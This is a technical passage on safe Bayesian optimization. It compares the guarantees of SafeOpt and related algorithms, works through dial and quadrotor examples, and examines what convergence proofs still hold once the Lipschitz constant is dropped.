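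On the dial with eleven positions, a run can stop far earlier than Theorem 1 requires. The first three tests were at positions 0, 0.3 and 0.9. With √β = 2, they leave no interval on the dial wider than 0.78, whatever the readings are. If the next two tests are at 0.6 and 1.0, the widest interval is just under 0.40, so a user who wants an accuracy of 0.4 can stop after these five tests. For the same accuracy and √β, Theorem 1 would require more than 3,300 tests if all positions are reachable, even with the smallest possible γ.

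The dial is an easy case because its kernel ties neighboring positions closely together and the noise is small. With more noise, the check takes longer, and no better proof can change that. On the quadrotor, 30 flights with the same controller would have left an interval of 1.4 units at that controller's setting, where one unit is the GP's standard deviation before any data. Berkenkamp and colleagues set this unit to 5% of the initial controller's performance, so the interval would have been almost 7% of it. Flights with other controllers give even less information about this one. The run therefore could not have certified its result to within 5%, even though the optimized controller flew visibly better than the initial one.

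*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* includes the check in its algorithm, which stops searching when the next setting's interval is narrower than a threshold the user chooses. The user doesn't need to know γ to run the algorithm this way.

If √β is too small, the check becomes easier to pass but less meaningful. With √β = 2, the intervals quickly become narrow enough to satisfy a small ε, but they aren't guaranteed to contain f, so passing the check shows only that the model's estimated uncertainty is low.

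### What the 2015 experiments show

Sui and colleagues designed their synthetic experiment, which compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB on random functions, to match the theory's assumptions. Each run had 100 tests on a grid of 2,500 settings, so it could test at most 4% of them. With the illustrative values used above, the published condition would require 17 million tests if every setting were reachable.

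The measure of progress was the gap between the best value in R̄₀(S₀) and the best value the algorithm had tested so far. SafeOpt's average gap over the 10,000 runs fell during the 100 tests. In a separate one-dimensional illustration, 100 tests were enough to narrow the possible maximizers to near-optimal settings and to certify almost all of R̄₀(S₀) as safe.

These results show that runs can make good progress long before t*, but not that the theorem's guarantee holds that early. An average can hide runs that got stuck, and random draws from a GP are rarely as difficult as the worst function that the assumptions allow. The measure also uses the true value of the best tested setting, whereas a user sees only noisy readings and may recommend a different setting.

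The same paper reports a test of the algorithm on ratings of 1,682 movies by 943 customers. The algorithm could recommend only movies that the customer had rated, and the safety threshold was the average rating. For one customer, the search started from "Return of the Jedi". SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above the threshold, whereas plain GP-UCB's fourth fell below it. The runs had 300 steps, but all the algorithms found a top-rated movie after fairly few.

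We can learn little about accuracy from the movie result, because ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and many movies share the highest one. Finding the single best controller among candidates whose values differ only slightly takes many more tests.

The runs on the spinal cord data, in which SafeOpt safely covered a large part of the reachable set, also had 300 steps, but for only 126 configurations. That is more than two tests per configuration, a much higher ratio than in the synthetic experiment. If the kernel ignored all similarities between configurations, each confidence interval would depend on only two or three measurements, so 300 steps could narrow every interval only if the noise was low.

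## Do the later algorithms of the family promise more?

The later SafeOpt algorithms largely keep the safety guarantee of Theorem 1. They differ more in their performance guarantees and the assumptions behind them.

*Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2023) describes a very simple safe search. It tests every certified setting until ordinary statistics can estimate its value to within ε/2, uses the Lipschitz rule to certify more settings, and then repeats the process with those. For a grid of 100 settings, all reachable, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 67 tests per setting are enough, or 6,700 in total. SafeOpt's published condition requires about 700,000 tests for the same guarantee, even with √β = 2.

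The simple search needs L and the noise level, but not a kernel or a norm bound. In practice it would often be slower than SafeOpt, because it learns nothing about a setting from tests of its neighbors. Still, it shows that a simple method can have a better convergence guarantee than SafeOpt's theorem provides.

### Several constraints under one δ

SafeOpt-MC separates the objective f from the safety constraints g₁, g₂ and so on. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat all of them as a single function of two inputs, the setting and an index that selects the objective or one of the constraints. If |I| is the number of functions, including the objective, each test returns |I| readings. The scaling factor is

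√βₜ = B + 4σ √(γ₍ₜ₋₁₎|I| + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where B bounds the norm of the combined function, σ describes the sub-Gaussian noise, and the index of γ is the number of readings so far, (t − 1) · |I|. With probability at least 1 − δ, all intervals for all functions are then correct at once. A quadrotor with five constraints therefore has the same limit on the risk of any violation as a quadrotor with one.

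The rest of the theorem has the same form as before. The set D must be finite, the functions must be Lipschitz continuous, and t* satisfies the condition in Theorem 1 with γ taken at |I| · t*. From t* on, the recommended setting's objective value is within ε of the best in the reachable set. The theorem generalizes the 2015 one, and the two have the same form if a single function serves as both objective and constraint.

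The bound grows with the number of functions. If the model treats the functions as independent and gives them the same kernel, γ grows roughly in proportion to |I|. In the worked example with 100 reachable settings, adding one constraint to the objective raises the bound from 700,000 to about 1.4 million tests, even if √β stays at 2.

The combined norm also grows, because the squared norms of independent functions add. Three functions with a norm bound of 2 each have a combined bound of 3.46. With σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and γ = 3 for each function, √β for the combined functions is 10.7. A user could instead give each function its own interval and a third of δ, which lowers √β to 7.7. Combining the functions therefore makes the intervals needlessly wide unless the kernel models real similarities between them.

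The algorithm also compares interval widths across all functions and uses one ε for all of them. The user therefore has to scale the functions so that an error of, say, 0.1 matters about equally in each.

### Separate stages for expansion and optimization

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this scaling problem by splitting the run into two stages. StageOpt first tests only expanders to enlarge the safe set, which doesn't require measuring the objective. It then runs GP-UCB on the objective inside that set. The first stage has an accuracy ε for the constraints and the second has a separate accuracy ζ for the objective, so a user can, for example, measure safety in degrees and performance in newtons.

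The theorems assume a finite set of settings, a norm bound for every function and a Lipschitz constant for every constraint. With n constraints, the expansion stage covers the ε-reachable region after t* tests, where t* again satisfies the condition in Theorem 1, with γ taken at n · t*. For the optimization stage, the paper's condition on the number of tests Y simplifies to

Y ≥ 32 β γ / ζ².

The algorithm then has a tested setting whose value is within ζ of the best in the region from the first stage.

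Each theorem counts tests from the start of its own stage, so the total is the sum of the two counts. With one constraint and the values of the worked example, this gives 700,000 + 128,000 = 828,000 tests. That is fewer than SafeOpt-MC's 1.4 million for a separate objective and constraint, but more than SafeOpt's 700,000 when one function is both objective and constraint. Most of the 128,000 tests for the optimization stage come from generous rounding, and using C₁ in place of 32 reduces them to about 6,900.

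The second theorem does not identify which tested setting is the good one. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues bound the average gap between the best value and the tested values, so at least one gap must be no larger than that bound. SafeOpt's recommendation rule, which picks the setting whose interval has the highest lower end, solves this problem. Their proof also implies that, at some test, the interval at the tested setting is no wider than ζ. GP-UCB tests the setting with the highest upper end, which is at least the best value, so the lower end there is at most ζ below the best value. The value at the recommended setting is therefore within ζ of the best.

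The proof for several constraints takes its confidence bound from a theorem about one function. With n constraints and an objective, the probability that at least one bound fails could therefore be as high as (n + 1)δ. Dividing δ by n + 1 fixes this and widens the confidence intervals only slightly.

The other problem is StageOpt's definition of an expander, which requires a single certified setting to be able to certify a new one for every constraint. But the reachable set also includes settings that need one neighbor for the first constraint and another for the second. StageOpt can rule out both neighbors as expanders before their intervals are narrow enough, and then it never certifies the new setting. SafeOpt-MC avoids this by counting a setting as an expander if it could help with at least one constraint.

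In a clinical experiment, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues used StageOpt to choose spinal stimulation patterns for a patient with paralysis in all four limbs. None of the 564 trials over ten weeks used an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials the results were better than those of the physician's best choice. This is encouraging but does not test the second theorem, because the algorithm learned from comparisons between patterns, while the theorem covers GP-UCB with numerical readings. The model also assumed that the patient's response would not change over the ten weeks.

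### Making another optimizer safe

SafeOpt and StageOpt both explore the whole reachable set, including parts that cannot contain the optimum. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, an add-on for an optimizer that does not account for safety. GoOSE explores only toward the points that the optimizer proposes.

GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of the settings it has certified as safe. It also keeps an optimistic set of those it might still certify if the constraint were ε below the upper ends of its confidence intervals. The optimizer proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If that setting is already certified, GoOSE evaluates the objective there. Otherwise it tests certified settings that could help certify the proposal, until it either certifies the proposal or removes it from the optimistic set.

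The constraint's norm must be bounded by B, and the set of settings must be finite. Turchetta and colleagues measure distance with the kernel, which lets them use B as the Lipschitz constant too. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that GoOSE enlarges the safe set by the same rule as SafeOpt, and the safety argument is also the same.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe. The condition in Theorem 1, with |R̄₀(S₀)| in place of |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1, determines t*. After at most t* tests of the constraint, the optimistic set contains R̄_ε(S₀) and lies inside the pessimistic set, which lies inside R̄₀(S₀). This holds for any rule that decides which uncertain settings to investigate first. For problems where each choice limits the next, such as a rover moving across terrain, the reachable set includes only places the rover can reach and leave safely.

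A corollary states that if the optimizer is deterministic given its data, GoOSE evaluates the same proposals as if the optimizer had been given a suitable safe set S at the start, with S between R̄_ε(S₀) and R̄₀(S₀). Any guarantee the optimizer has on S therefore also holds under GoOSE, which adds no optimality guarantee of its own.

For this corollary to hold, the optimizer must be deterministic and must also make the same choice when other settings are removed from the list. GP-UCB does, because it scores each setting separately and picks the highest score. An optimizer that scores each setting relative to all the others may choose differently when it sees the longer list at first.

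GoOSE's bound counts only safety tests, not the optimizer's own evaluations. In the worked example it is about as large as SafeOpt's, but a much smaller bound can be proved, at least when any setting may follow any other. GoOSE tests the constraint only at settings whose intervals are wider than ε, and it repeats the Lipschitz rule until no further setting passes. The argument that counts the information limit once therefore applies directly and gives fewer than C₁βγ/ε² safety tests, or about 6,900 in the example.

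Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE with GP-UCB on random functions over one- and two-dimensional grids, and its average gap fell faster than SafeOpt's and StageOpt's. In simulated rover missions on Mars terrain, it found a first safe path with 30% of the samples that an earlier algorithm with exploration guarantees needed. These runs used a constant √β of 3 and the GP-only rule, so the theorem does not cover them.

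### Cumulative regret and the final recommendation

Theorem 1 promises a good setting at the end, however poor the earlier tests were. If every test affects a patient or a customer, the user also cares about performance along the way. Cumulative regret measures this by adding up the gaps over all T tests:

R_T = Σₜ (f(x*) − f(xₜ)),

where x* is the best setting in the benchmark. An algorithm has no regret, in the technical sense, if the average R_T / T approaches zero as T grows.

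An algorithm can do well on one kind of promise and poorly on the other. Suppose it tests a setting with a gap of 0.5 for 99 tests and then finds the best one. Its final recommendation is perfect, but its cumulative regret is 49.5. Conversely, a cumulative regret of 100 over 10,000 tests means an average gap of only 0.01, but 100 of those tests, including the last, could each have a gap of 1.

A small average gap guarantees that at least one tested setting is good. If the user picks one of them at random, the expected gap equals the average. For algorithms based on upper confidence bounds, the setting whose confidence interval has the highest lower end is a good choice, as with StageOpt. But a guarantee about the final recommendation does not usefully limit the regret. SafeOpt may keep testing poor expanders because their intervals are wide, and its theorem holds however poor those settings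 are.

### What SGP-UCB assumes for its regret bound

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) proves a bound on cumulative regret. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, first tests random settings from the seed set for T′ rounds. It then runs GP-UCB among the settings that pass the GP-only rule, so it needs no Lipschitz constant.

The benchmark x* is the best setting in all of D with g(x) ≥ h + ε, whether or not a chain of certified settings connects it to the seeds. It is at least as good as SafeOpt's benchmark and can lie in a separate safe region. In the first phase, the algorithm has to learn enough about g to certify x* from a distance.

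For a constraint that is a weighted sum of d known features, such as a straight line or a polynomial, the bound is

R_T ≤ Δ T′ + √(C₁ T β γ_T),

with probability at least 1 − 3δ and for sufficiently large T. Here Δ limits how much f can vary over D, and T′ is the larger of 8σ²β / (λ ε²) and (8/λ) ln(d/δ). In these formulas λ is not the GP's noise variance. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the average feature matrix over the seed set, which measures how well the seeds determine the constraint in the direction they reveal least about. The number β depends only logarithmically on T, so the average regret goes to zero.

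The main extra assumption is λ > 0, which requires at least d seeds with linearly independent features. A quadratic constraint in two parameters has six features, so it needs at least six seeds. For a squared exponential kernel, Amani and colleagues approximate the constraint with finitely many features, and the number of seeds their analysis requires grows with the length of the run.

T′ also depends on where the seeds are. Suppose the constraint on the dial is a straight line, with a noise variance of 0.01, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a planned run of 10,000 tests. If the seeds are the two ends of the dial, T′ is about 4,200. If they are positions 0 and 0.1, T′ is about 320,000, many times longer than the planned run, because noisy readings at two points so close together give a poor estimate of the line's slope.

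For some constraints, no number of tests on the seeds can reveal which other points are safe. Losalka and Scarlett consider a Matérn kernel and a function that is zero on the whole seed set but can have bumps elsewhere, some safe and some unsafe. SafeOpt's smaller benchmark avoids this difficulty because it includes only what the algorithm can reach step by step.

SGP-UCB's guarantee is also Bayesian, since it assumes that f and g are drawn from GPs with known kernels, so it is different from SafeOpt's rather than stronger. GoOSE with GP-UCB had already provided a bound on regret against the reachable benchmark in 2019, excluding its limited number of safety tests.

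Experiments by Amani and colleagues confirm that performance depends heavily on the number of seeds. They averaged 30 runs of 500 tests on 100 settings. SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt when there were many seeds, but did poorly when there were few. With a medium number, StageOpt did comparatively well.

### What monotonicity buys

In some problems, the user knows that more of one input always brings the system closer to danger. In one experiment, Losalka and Scarlett apply a torque s to a pendulum that starts at angle x, and too much torque swings it past the upright position. They assume that f(s, x) never falls as s rises, and here a setting is safe if f is at most the threshold h. They also assume that s = 0 is safe for every x and that at least one setting is unsafe.

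For each x, the safe values of s then form one interval that starts at zero, so every x has its own seed at s = 0 and no unsafe gap can block the search. The algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds for each x the largest s at which the upper end of the confidence interval equals h. Among these candidates, it tests the one with the largest standard deviation.

The user wants values as close to the threshold h as safety allows, so the regret of a test is h − f. At the tested setting, the upper end of the confidence interval is h and the interval contains f, so the regret is at most the interval's width, 2√βσ. The cumulative regret over T tests is then of order √(T β γ_T). This result assumes a norm bound and sub-Gaussian noise but doesn't need a Lipschitz constant.

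A second theorem concerns the boundary of the safe region. After

T ≥ 32 β γ / ε²

tests, any safe setting that the algorithm still leaves out has a value within ε of the threshold. The worked example gives 128,000 tests, or 6,900 with C₁ in place of 32, and the number doesn't depend on how many settings there are. This is a stronger result than SafeOpt's for problems of this kind, since it covers the whole safe region and not just a reachable part. On a continuous domain, γ still has to grow more slowly than √T for the bound to be finite.

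If the monotonicity assumption is wrong, the tests remain safe as long as the intervals are correct and s = 0 is safe, because the algorithm judges the safety of each tested setting with s above zero by the upper end of that setting's own interval. But it no longer follows that all smaller values of s are safe too, so a user who later relies on an untested one could be in danger.

*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) treats the objective and the constraint as separate functions and recovers both theorems as special cases.

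### The guarantees side by side

Every algorithm here still needs seeds that are actually safe, a suitable kernel, a correct noise level and functions that do not change during the run. All except SGP-UCB also need a valid norm bound. SGP-UCB instead relies on the GP prior being correct.

SafeOpt-MC, StageOpt and GoOSE also combine a version of Chowdhury and Gopalan's scaling factor with the actual noise variance σ², which can make the intervals too narrow. The determinant formula shows that the factor in SafeOpt-MC and GoOSE is large enough if σ is at least 0.35, and the factor in StageOpt is large enough if σ is at least 1. For smaller σ, a user should use the determinant formula instead.

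The table leaves out these shared conditions. "Growth" omits constants, and β and γ refer to the number of readings that each theorem specifies.

| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Benchmark | What the bound limits | Growth | Finite domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Norm bound, L, bounded noise | Best value in R̄_ε(S₀) | Tests before the recommendation is within ε | βγ · \|R̄₀(S₀)\| / ε² | Yes |
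| SafeOpt-MC | Joint norm bound, L | Best objective value in R̄_ε(S₀) | Tests before the recommendation is within ε | βγ · \|R̄₀(S₀)\| / ε², with γ at \|I\| · t | Yes |
| StageOpt | Norm bound for each function, L for each constraint | Best objective value in the region from stage one | Tests in each stage | βγ · \|R̄₀(S₀)\| / ε², then βγ / ζ² | Yes |
| GoOSE | Norm bound for the constraint, which also supplies L | The optimizer's own goal on a set between R̄_ε(S₀) and R̄₀(S₀) | Safety tests only | βγ · \|R̄₀(S₀)\| / ε² | Yes |
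| SGP-UCB | Functions drawn from known GPs, informative seeds | Best objective value where g ≥ h + ε | Cumulative regret | T′ + √(Tβγ) | Yes |
| M-SafeUCB | Norm bound, f monotone in s, s = 0 always safe | The threshold h | Cumulative regret, and tests to find the safe boundary | √(Tβγ), and βγ / ε² | No, but the algorithm checks every x in turn |

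## What is still guaranteed when the Lipschitz constant is dropped?

Theorem 1 needs a Lipschitz constant L, but Berkenkamp and colleagues flew their quadrotor with a version of SafeOpt that doesn't use one, and the public code leaves it out by default. Without L, the algorithm keeps its safety guarantee, but the convergence proof no longer applies, and in some cases the search never moves beyond the initial safe set.

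### Why users drop L

Berkenkamp and colleagues leave out L for two reasons. A suitable value is hard to find, and a wrong one makes the search either too cautious or unsafe. The kernel also already includes an assumption about smoothness, and they find a kernel easier to choose than a Lipschitz constant. For the quadrotor, they set the lengthscale to 0.05 because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a controller parameter to alter performance substantially. An engineer can often make such a judgment without knowing the steepest slope anywhere in the range.

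The same three researchers had already removed L from the algorithm in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Their safe set is

Sₜ = S₀ ∪ { x in D : μₜ₋₁(x) − √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x) ≥ h }.

The GP-only rule certifies a setting if the lower end of its own confidence interval meets the threshold, and the seeds always stay in the safe set. With several constraints, the lower end must meet the threshold for each one.

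With √β = 2, the first reading on the dial, 1.0 at position 0, gave confidence intervals with lower ends of 0.53 at position 0.1, 0.12 at position 0.2 and −0.29 at position 0.3. The GP-only rule therefore certified positions 0.1 and 0.2. The Lipschitz rule with L = 2 also certified position 0.3.

### Why the tests remain safe

Lemma 2 in Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test under the GP-only rule is safe. This holds because, with that probability, the intervals contain f at every setting and step. If the lower end of the interval at a setting is at least h, then so is f there. The only other settings in Sₜ are the seeds, which are safe by assumption.

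The safety proof for the Lipschitz rule needed induction because the rule certified each new setting from an older one. Without the Lipschitz constant, the algorithm certifies each setting using only that setting's own confidence interval, so an L that is too low can no longer cause an unsafe test. The algorithm may still test an unsafe seed, but it doesn't use the seed's assumed safety to certify any other setting.

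Lemma 2 still requires a √β large enough for the confidence intervals to hold jointly, which in turn requires the norm bound B. Users no longer have to supply a Lipschitz constant, but safety now depends entirely on the other values they supply.

### How far one measurement reaches

A small calculation shows what the GP-only rule asks for. Take a squared exponential kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and a threshold of 0. Suppose that the only data is an exact, noise-free value y at one setting, and consider a neighbor r lengthscales away. The GP gives the neighbor

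μ = y · exp(−r²/2) and σ = √(1 − exp(−r²)),

so the rule certifies it if

y ≥ √β · √(exp(r²) − 1).

For a neighbor 0.1 lengthscales away, the second root is 0.100, so the known value must be at least 0.2 if √β = 2 and at least 1.0 if √β = 10. For small distances, the required value is about √β · r, so the rule behaves as if the Lipschitz constant were √β divided by the lengthscale.

The norm bound B also implies a Lipschitz constant. An earlier section gave the inequality |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B · √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))). For this kernel, the right-hand side is never more than B · ‖x − x′‖/l, where l is the lengthscale, so L = B/l is a valid Lipschitz constant. For the kernel used on the quadrotor, a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, the same calculation gives L = √3 · B/l if k(x, x) = 1.

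The table compares the smallest value y that certifies a neighbor under each rule, with B = 2.

| Distance in lengthscales | GP-only rule, √β = 2 | GP-only rule, √β = 10 | Lipschitz rule, L = B/l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 5.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.62 | 13.11 | 2.00 |

A function with norm at most 2 never exceeds 2, so it cannot reach the larger values in the table. With √β = 10, a single measurement of such a function can certify only settings within 0.2 lengthscales.

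For one exact value and a valid √β, the Lipschitz rule with L = B/l is never more cautious than the GP-only rule, because a valid √β is at least B. The GP-only rule has the advantage when several measurements form a pattern. In an earlier example, the exact values at dial positions 0 and 0.1 were both 0.15, and the Lipschitz rule couldn't certify position 0.2 from them, even with L = 2. The GP predicts 0.144 there with a standard deviation of 0.055. With √β = 2, the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.03, so the GP-only rule certifies the position. This √β is valid for exact readings and B = 2, since the noise term in the formula vanishes.

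### Where the convergence proof breaks

The original proof relies on a step that Berkenkamp and colleagues state as Lemma 7. If the safe set does not yet contain the whole reachable set, the Lipschitz rule must add some missing setting x′ once the interval at a suitable certified setting x is narrow enough.

This step fails under the GP-only rule because a narrow interval at x does not guarantee that the lower end of the interval at x′ meets the threshold. Tests at x cannot reduce the standard deviation at x′ below the level that would remain if f(x) were known exactly.

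In the dial example, dropping the Lipschitz constant can keep the safe set from growing after the first reading. Let f be 1 at position 0, with B = 2, noise of at most 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a GP noise variance of 0.01. After one reading, the determinant formula from the section on confidence bounds gives √β = 5.26. If the reading is 1.0, the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.47 at position 0 and −0.19 at position 0.1. The Lipschitz rule with L = B/l = 4 certifies position 0.1, because 0.47 − 0.4 is above 0. The GP-only rule certifies no new position, because it requires the lower end at the new position itself to be above 0.

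More tests at position 0 do not help. Even if they revealed the value there exactly, the standard deviation at position 0.1 would still be 0.198, and certification would require a √β of at most 4.95. The valid √β exceeds 4.95 after one reading and keeps growing. The search therefore stays at its seed forever, although with the Lipschitz rule and the same B it could leave after one test.

Berkenkamp and colleagues write that full exploration is difficult to prove without L. The example shows that the GP-only rule can fail to explore fully, as measured by the benchmark of Theorem 1. Any proof of full exploration for this rule would need a different benchmark or extra conditions on √β, the kernel and the spacing of the settings.

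A finer grid would let this search continue. If the user adds a position at 0.05, the GP-only rule can certify it for any √β below about 10. The user can then test there and move outward in smaller steps. With this rule, it therefore makes sense to keep the spacing well below a lengthscale, and smaller still if √β is large.

### A safe set that can shrink

Besides dropping L, the practical version by Berkenkamp and colleagues uses only the latest GP interval instead of intersecting it with the previous ones. A certified setting can then lose its certificate, either because new readings lower the prediction or because √β grows.

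In the dial example with √β = 2, the GP-only rule has certified positions 0.1 and 0.2. If the next test, at position 0.1, returns 0.55, the prediction at position 0.2 drops from 0.91 to 0.31. The standard deviation there also falls, from 0.40 to 0.19, but not by enough to offset the lower prediction. The lower end of the confidence interval therefore moves from 0.12 to −0.07, and position 0.2 leaves the safe set.

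The original proof bounds the number of stages only because the safe set never shrinks. If settings can leave the set and return, that bound no longer holds. The candidates' confidence intervals may also widen again within a stage, so the bound on their widths fails too.

The algorithm can easily keep the safe set from shrinking by retaining every setting it has ever certified, or by going back to intersected intervals. If all the intervals are correct at every step, a setting that once passed the rule is safe, so keeping it does not increase the failure probability δ. With a constant √β, this is less attractive because the user then relies on every earlier interval as well as the latest one. Neither change repairs the broken step in Lemma 7.

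### Keeping a finite L alongside the GP

Sui and colleagues had already considered certification by the GP in 2015. Their mixed rule admits x′ if some x in the previous safe set satisfies

max { ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′), ℓₜ(x′) } ≥ h.

A setting can qualify as safe through the Lipschitz rule or through its own confidence interval. Both methods require all the confidence intervals to be correct, so combining them uses no more of the allowed failure probability δ.

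The convergence theorem still holds because the Lipschitz rule still admits every setting that the proof needs, and the GP can only add more. In the condition on t*, the number of settings in D replaces |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1. The safe set starts with at least one seed, so it can grow at most |D| − 1 times. Adding the final stage, in which it doesn't grow, gives at most |D| stages.

Sui and colleagues call this a worse bound, and it can be much worse. In the worked example with 100 reachable settings, the published condition required about 700,000 tests. If those settings belong to a grid of 2,500, the mixed rule raises this to about 17 million. But if the algorithm repeats the mixed rule before each test until no further setting passes, the tighter count from the section on convergence also applies and gives about 6,900 tests in both cases.

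The mixed rule also makes the search less sensitive to L. A user who is unsure of L can enter a high value, which is more likely to be valid, and let the GP certify settings that the Lipschitz rule misses. An L that is too low is still dangerous, because the Lipschitz half of the rule can admit an unsafe setting.

A user who has a valid B and a squared exponential kernel with k(x, x) = 1 can set L = B/l without knowing anything else. The mixed rule with this L keeps both halves of the theorem, so such a user has little reason to drop the Lipschitz rule altogether.

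### Setting L to infinity

Sui and colleagues add that one can certify settings using the confidence intervals alone, by setting L = ∞. The theorem for the mixed rule still formally holds in this case, but it guarantees almost nothing.

The benchmark also depends on L. With L = ∞, the reachability operator adds no settings, so R̄_ε(S₀) is the seed set and f*_ε is the value of the best seed. An algorithm could meet the optimality guarantee by testing only the seeds until it identified the best one.

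With L = ∞, there are also no expanders under the 2015 definition, so the algorithm tests only possible maximizers. The safe set may still grow when those tests happen to certify a neighboring setting, but the algorithm no longer tests a poor setting at the edge of the safe set to find out what lies beyond it. Safe-UCB got stuck for the same reason in the 2015 experiments.

On a finite grid, a large but finite L has the same effect. Neighboring positions on the dial are 0.1 apart, and a norm of at most 2 keeps f at or below 2, so for any L above 20, the benchmark with a threshold of 0 is the best seed. With a cautiously large L in the mixed rule, the theorem can therefore still hold but guarantee nothing better than the best seed.

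### Expanders from imagined measurements

Without L, the algorithm needs another way to find expanders. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* uses hypothetical measurements. For each safe setting, the algorithm updates a copy of the GP as if a test there had returned the upper end of the interval. The setting is an expander if the GP-only rule would then certify at least one new setting.

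On the dial after the first reading, the upper end of the confidence interval at position 0.2 is 1.70. If the algorithm added this value to the GP as an ordinary noisy reading, with √β = 2, it would certify positions 0.3 to 0.7 as safe, so position 0.2 is an expander. Position 0.1 is also an expander. Position 0 is not, because even a second reading of 1.19 there, the upper end of its interval, would leave the lower end at position 0.3 below 0.

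This method keeps the deliberate search at the edge, which setting L = ∞ removes. But Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that it adds computing time. With 1,000 safe settings on a grid of 2,500, a direct implementation may have to update the GP 1,000 times and check 1,500 intervals after each update before running one real test.

The expander test also accounts for only one new measurement at a time. Suppose an uncertified setting lies between two seeds, one lengthscale from each, with k(x, x) = 1, a threshold of 0, √β = 2 and exact readings. Before any data, the upper confidence bound at each seed is 2. An imagined value of 2 at one seed gives the middle setting a lower bound of −0.38, so neither seed counts as an expander. Values of 2 at both seeds would raise that lower bound to 0.95, which is enough to certify the setting. SafeOpt would still test the seeds as possible maximizers, but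 an algorithm that explored only through expanders would stop immediately.

The convergence proof fails at the rule for classifying new settings as safe. Imagined measurements do not fix this either, because they affect only which safe setting the algorithm tests.

### What the quadrotor flights can show

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor, using overhead cameras to measure its position. All the experiments used the GP-only rule. The first tuned two gains of a linear controller, with √β = 2. In each flight, the quadrotor had to move one meter to a new position, and they scored its performance over five seconds. The search range for both gains ran from −0.6 to 0.1 and deliberately included positive values, which certainly cause a crash. The search started from a poor but stable controller with both gains at −0.4.

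The safety constraint applied only to performance and was meant to exclude controllers much worse than the initial one. (The printed formula has a sign problem. Taken literally, it gives the initial controller a negative value and so makes it unsafe.) Over 30 flights, the algorithm tested no controller that performed below the threshold. The first three tests were close to the initial controller, later ones spread more coarsely over the safe region, and the last ones refined the best area.

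These flights show that the GP-only rule can produce a useful search on real hardware within a practical number of tests. They provide little evidence about the probability of an unsafe run, because a single run would have a 5% chance of being clean even if 95% of such runs contained a violation.

The experiment also lies outside Lemma 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the GP's prior standard deviation to 5% of the initial controller's performance value, so that value is 20 standard deviations from the prior mean of zero. In these units, a function's value cannot exceed its norm. The norm was therefore at least 20, and so was any valid √β for a fixed function, which is ten times the factor of 2 they used. The GP's lower bound at the initial controller would have needed seven flights there to meet the threshold with a factor of 20, assuming readings equal to the true value. With a factor of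 2, one flight was enough to certify controllers almost 0.05 away.

The flights cannot show whether the search explored fully, because nobody knows the real vehicle's true safe region. A map of the GP-certified region doesn't show what the search missed.

In a second experiment, which failed in a different way, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two parameters of a nonlinear controller, a time constant and a damping ratio. The constraint was again on performance alone, this time on tracking error. The search moved to very aggressive controllers, which amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. The crash doesn't count against the GP-only rule in particular, because tracking error was a poor measure of safety on this task and a correct L would not have changed that.

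They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, since a quadrotor that oscillates around its target turns rapidly. With both constraints, the search stopped expanding before it violated either. It found somewhat faster controllers by also increasing the damping. In a third experiment, the quadrotor followed a circle with a one-meter radius, with limits on both tracking error and angular velocity. All the tested controllers stayed within the limits. The algorithm then treated the speed as a context and raised it from 1 to 1.8 meters per second without leaving the safe set.

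### A benchmark without L

To address the missing convergence proof, Bottero and colleagues introduce a new algorithm, ISE-BO, and a new benchmark. ISE-BO uses the GP-only rule and keeps every setting it has certified, so its safe set never shrinks. Its safety guarantee is the same as Lemma 2's.

For a safe setting x and any other setting z, ISE-BO estimates how much a reading at x would reduce the uncertainty about whether z is safe. This uncertainty is largest when the GP assigns equal probability to z being safe and unsafe, and it is close to zero when the predicted value at z lies many standard deviations from the safety threshold. ISE-BO also scores each safe setting by how much a reading there would reveal about the best safe value, and it runs the test with the highest score of either kind. It therefore needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor hypothetical measurements to define expanders.

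The new benchmark replaces the Lipschitz rule in the reachability operator with a condition on GPs. Bottero and colleagues call a GP well behaved if its confidence intervals have contained the true constraint at every setting and every step so far. Given a safe set S, they consider all well-behaved GPs with √β · σ ≤ ε on S, whatever data produced them. The operator R_ε(S) returns the settings that all these GPs certify as safe. Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the seed, gives the reachable set, and the benchmark is the best value in that set.

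For a finite set of settings, the first theorem guarantees that a search using only the information score for safety certifies this whole reachable set with probability at least 1 − δ. The search needs at most N_S · N_ε tests, where N_S is the number of truly safe settings and N_ε serves as the length of a stage. A second theorem covers the combined search with an approximation of the second score, and guarantees that the model's uncertainty at the best reachable setting also becomes small.

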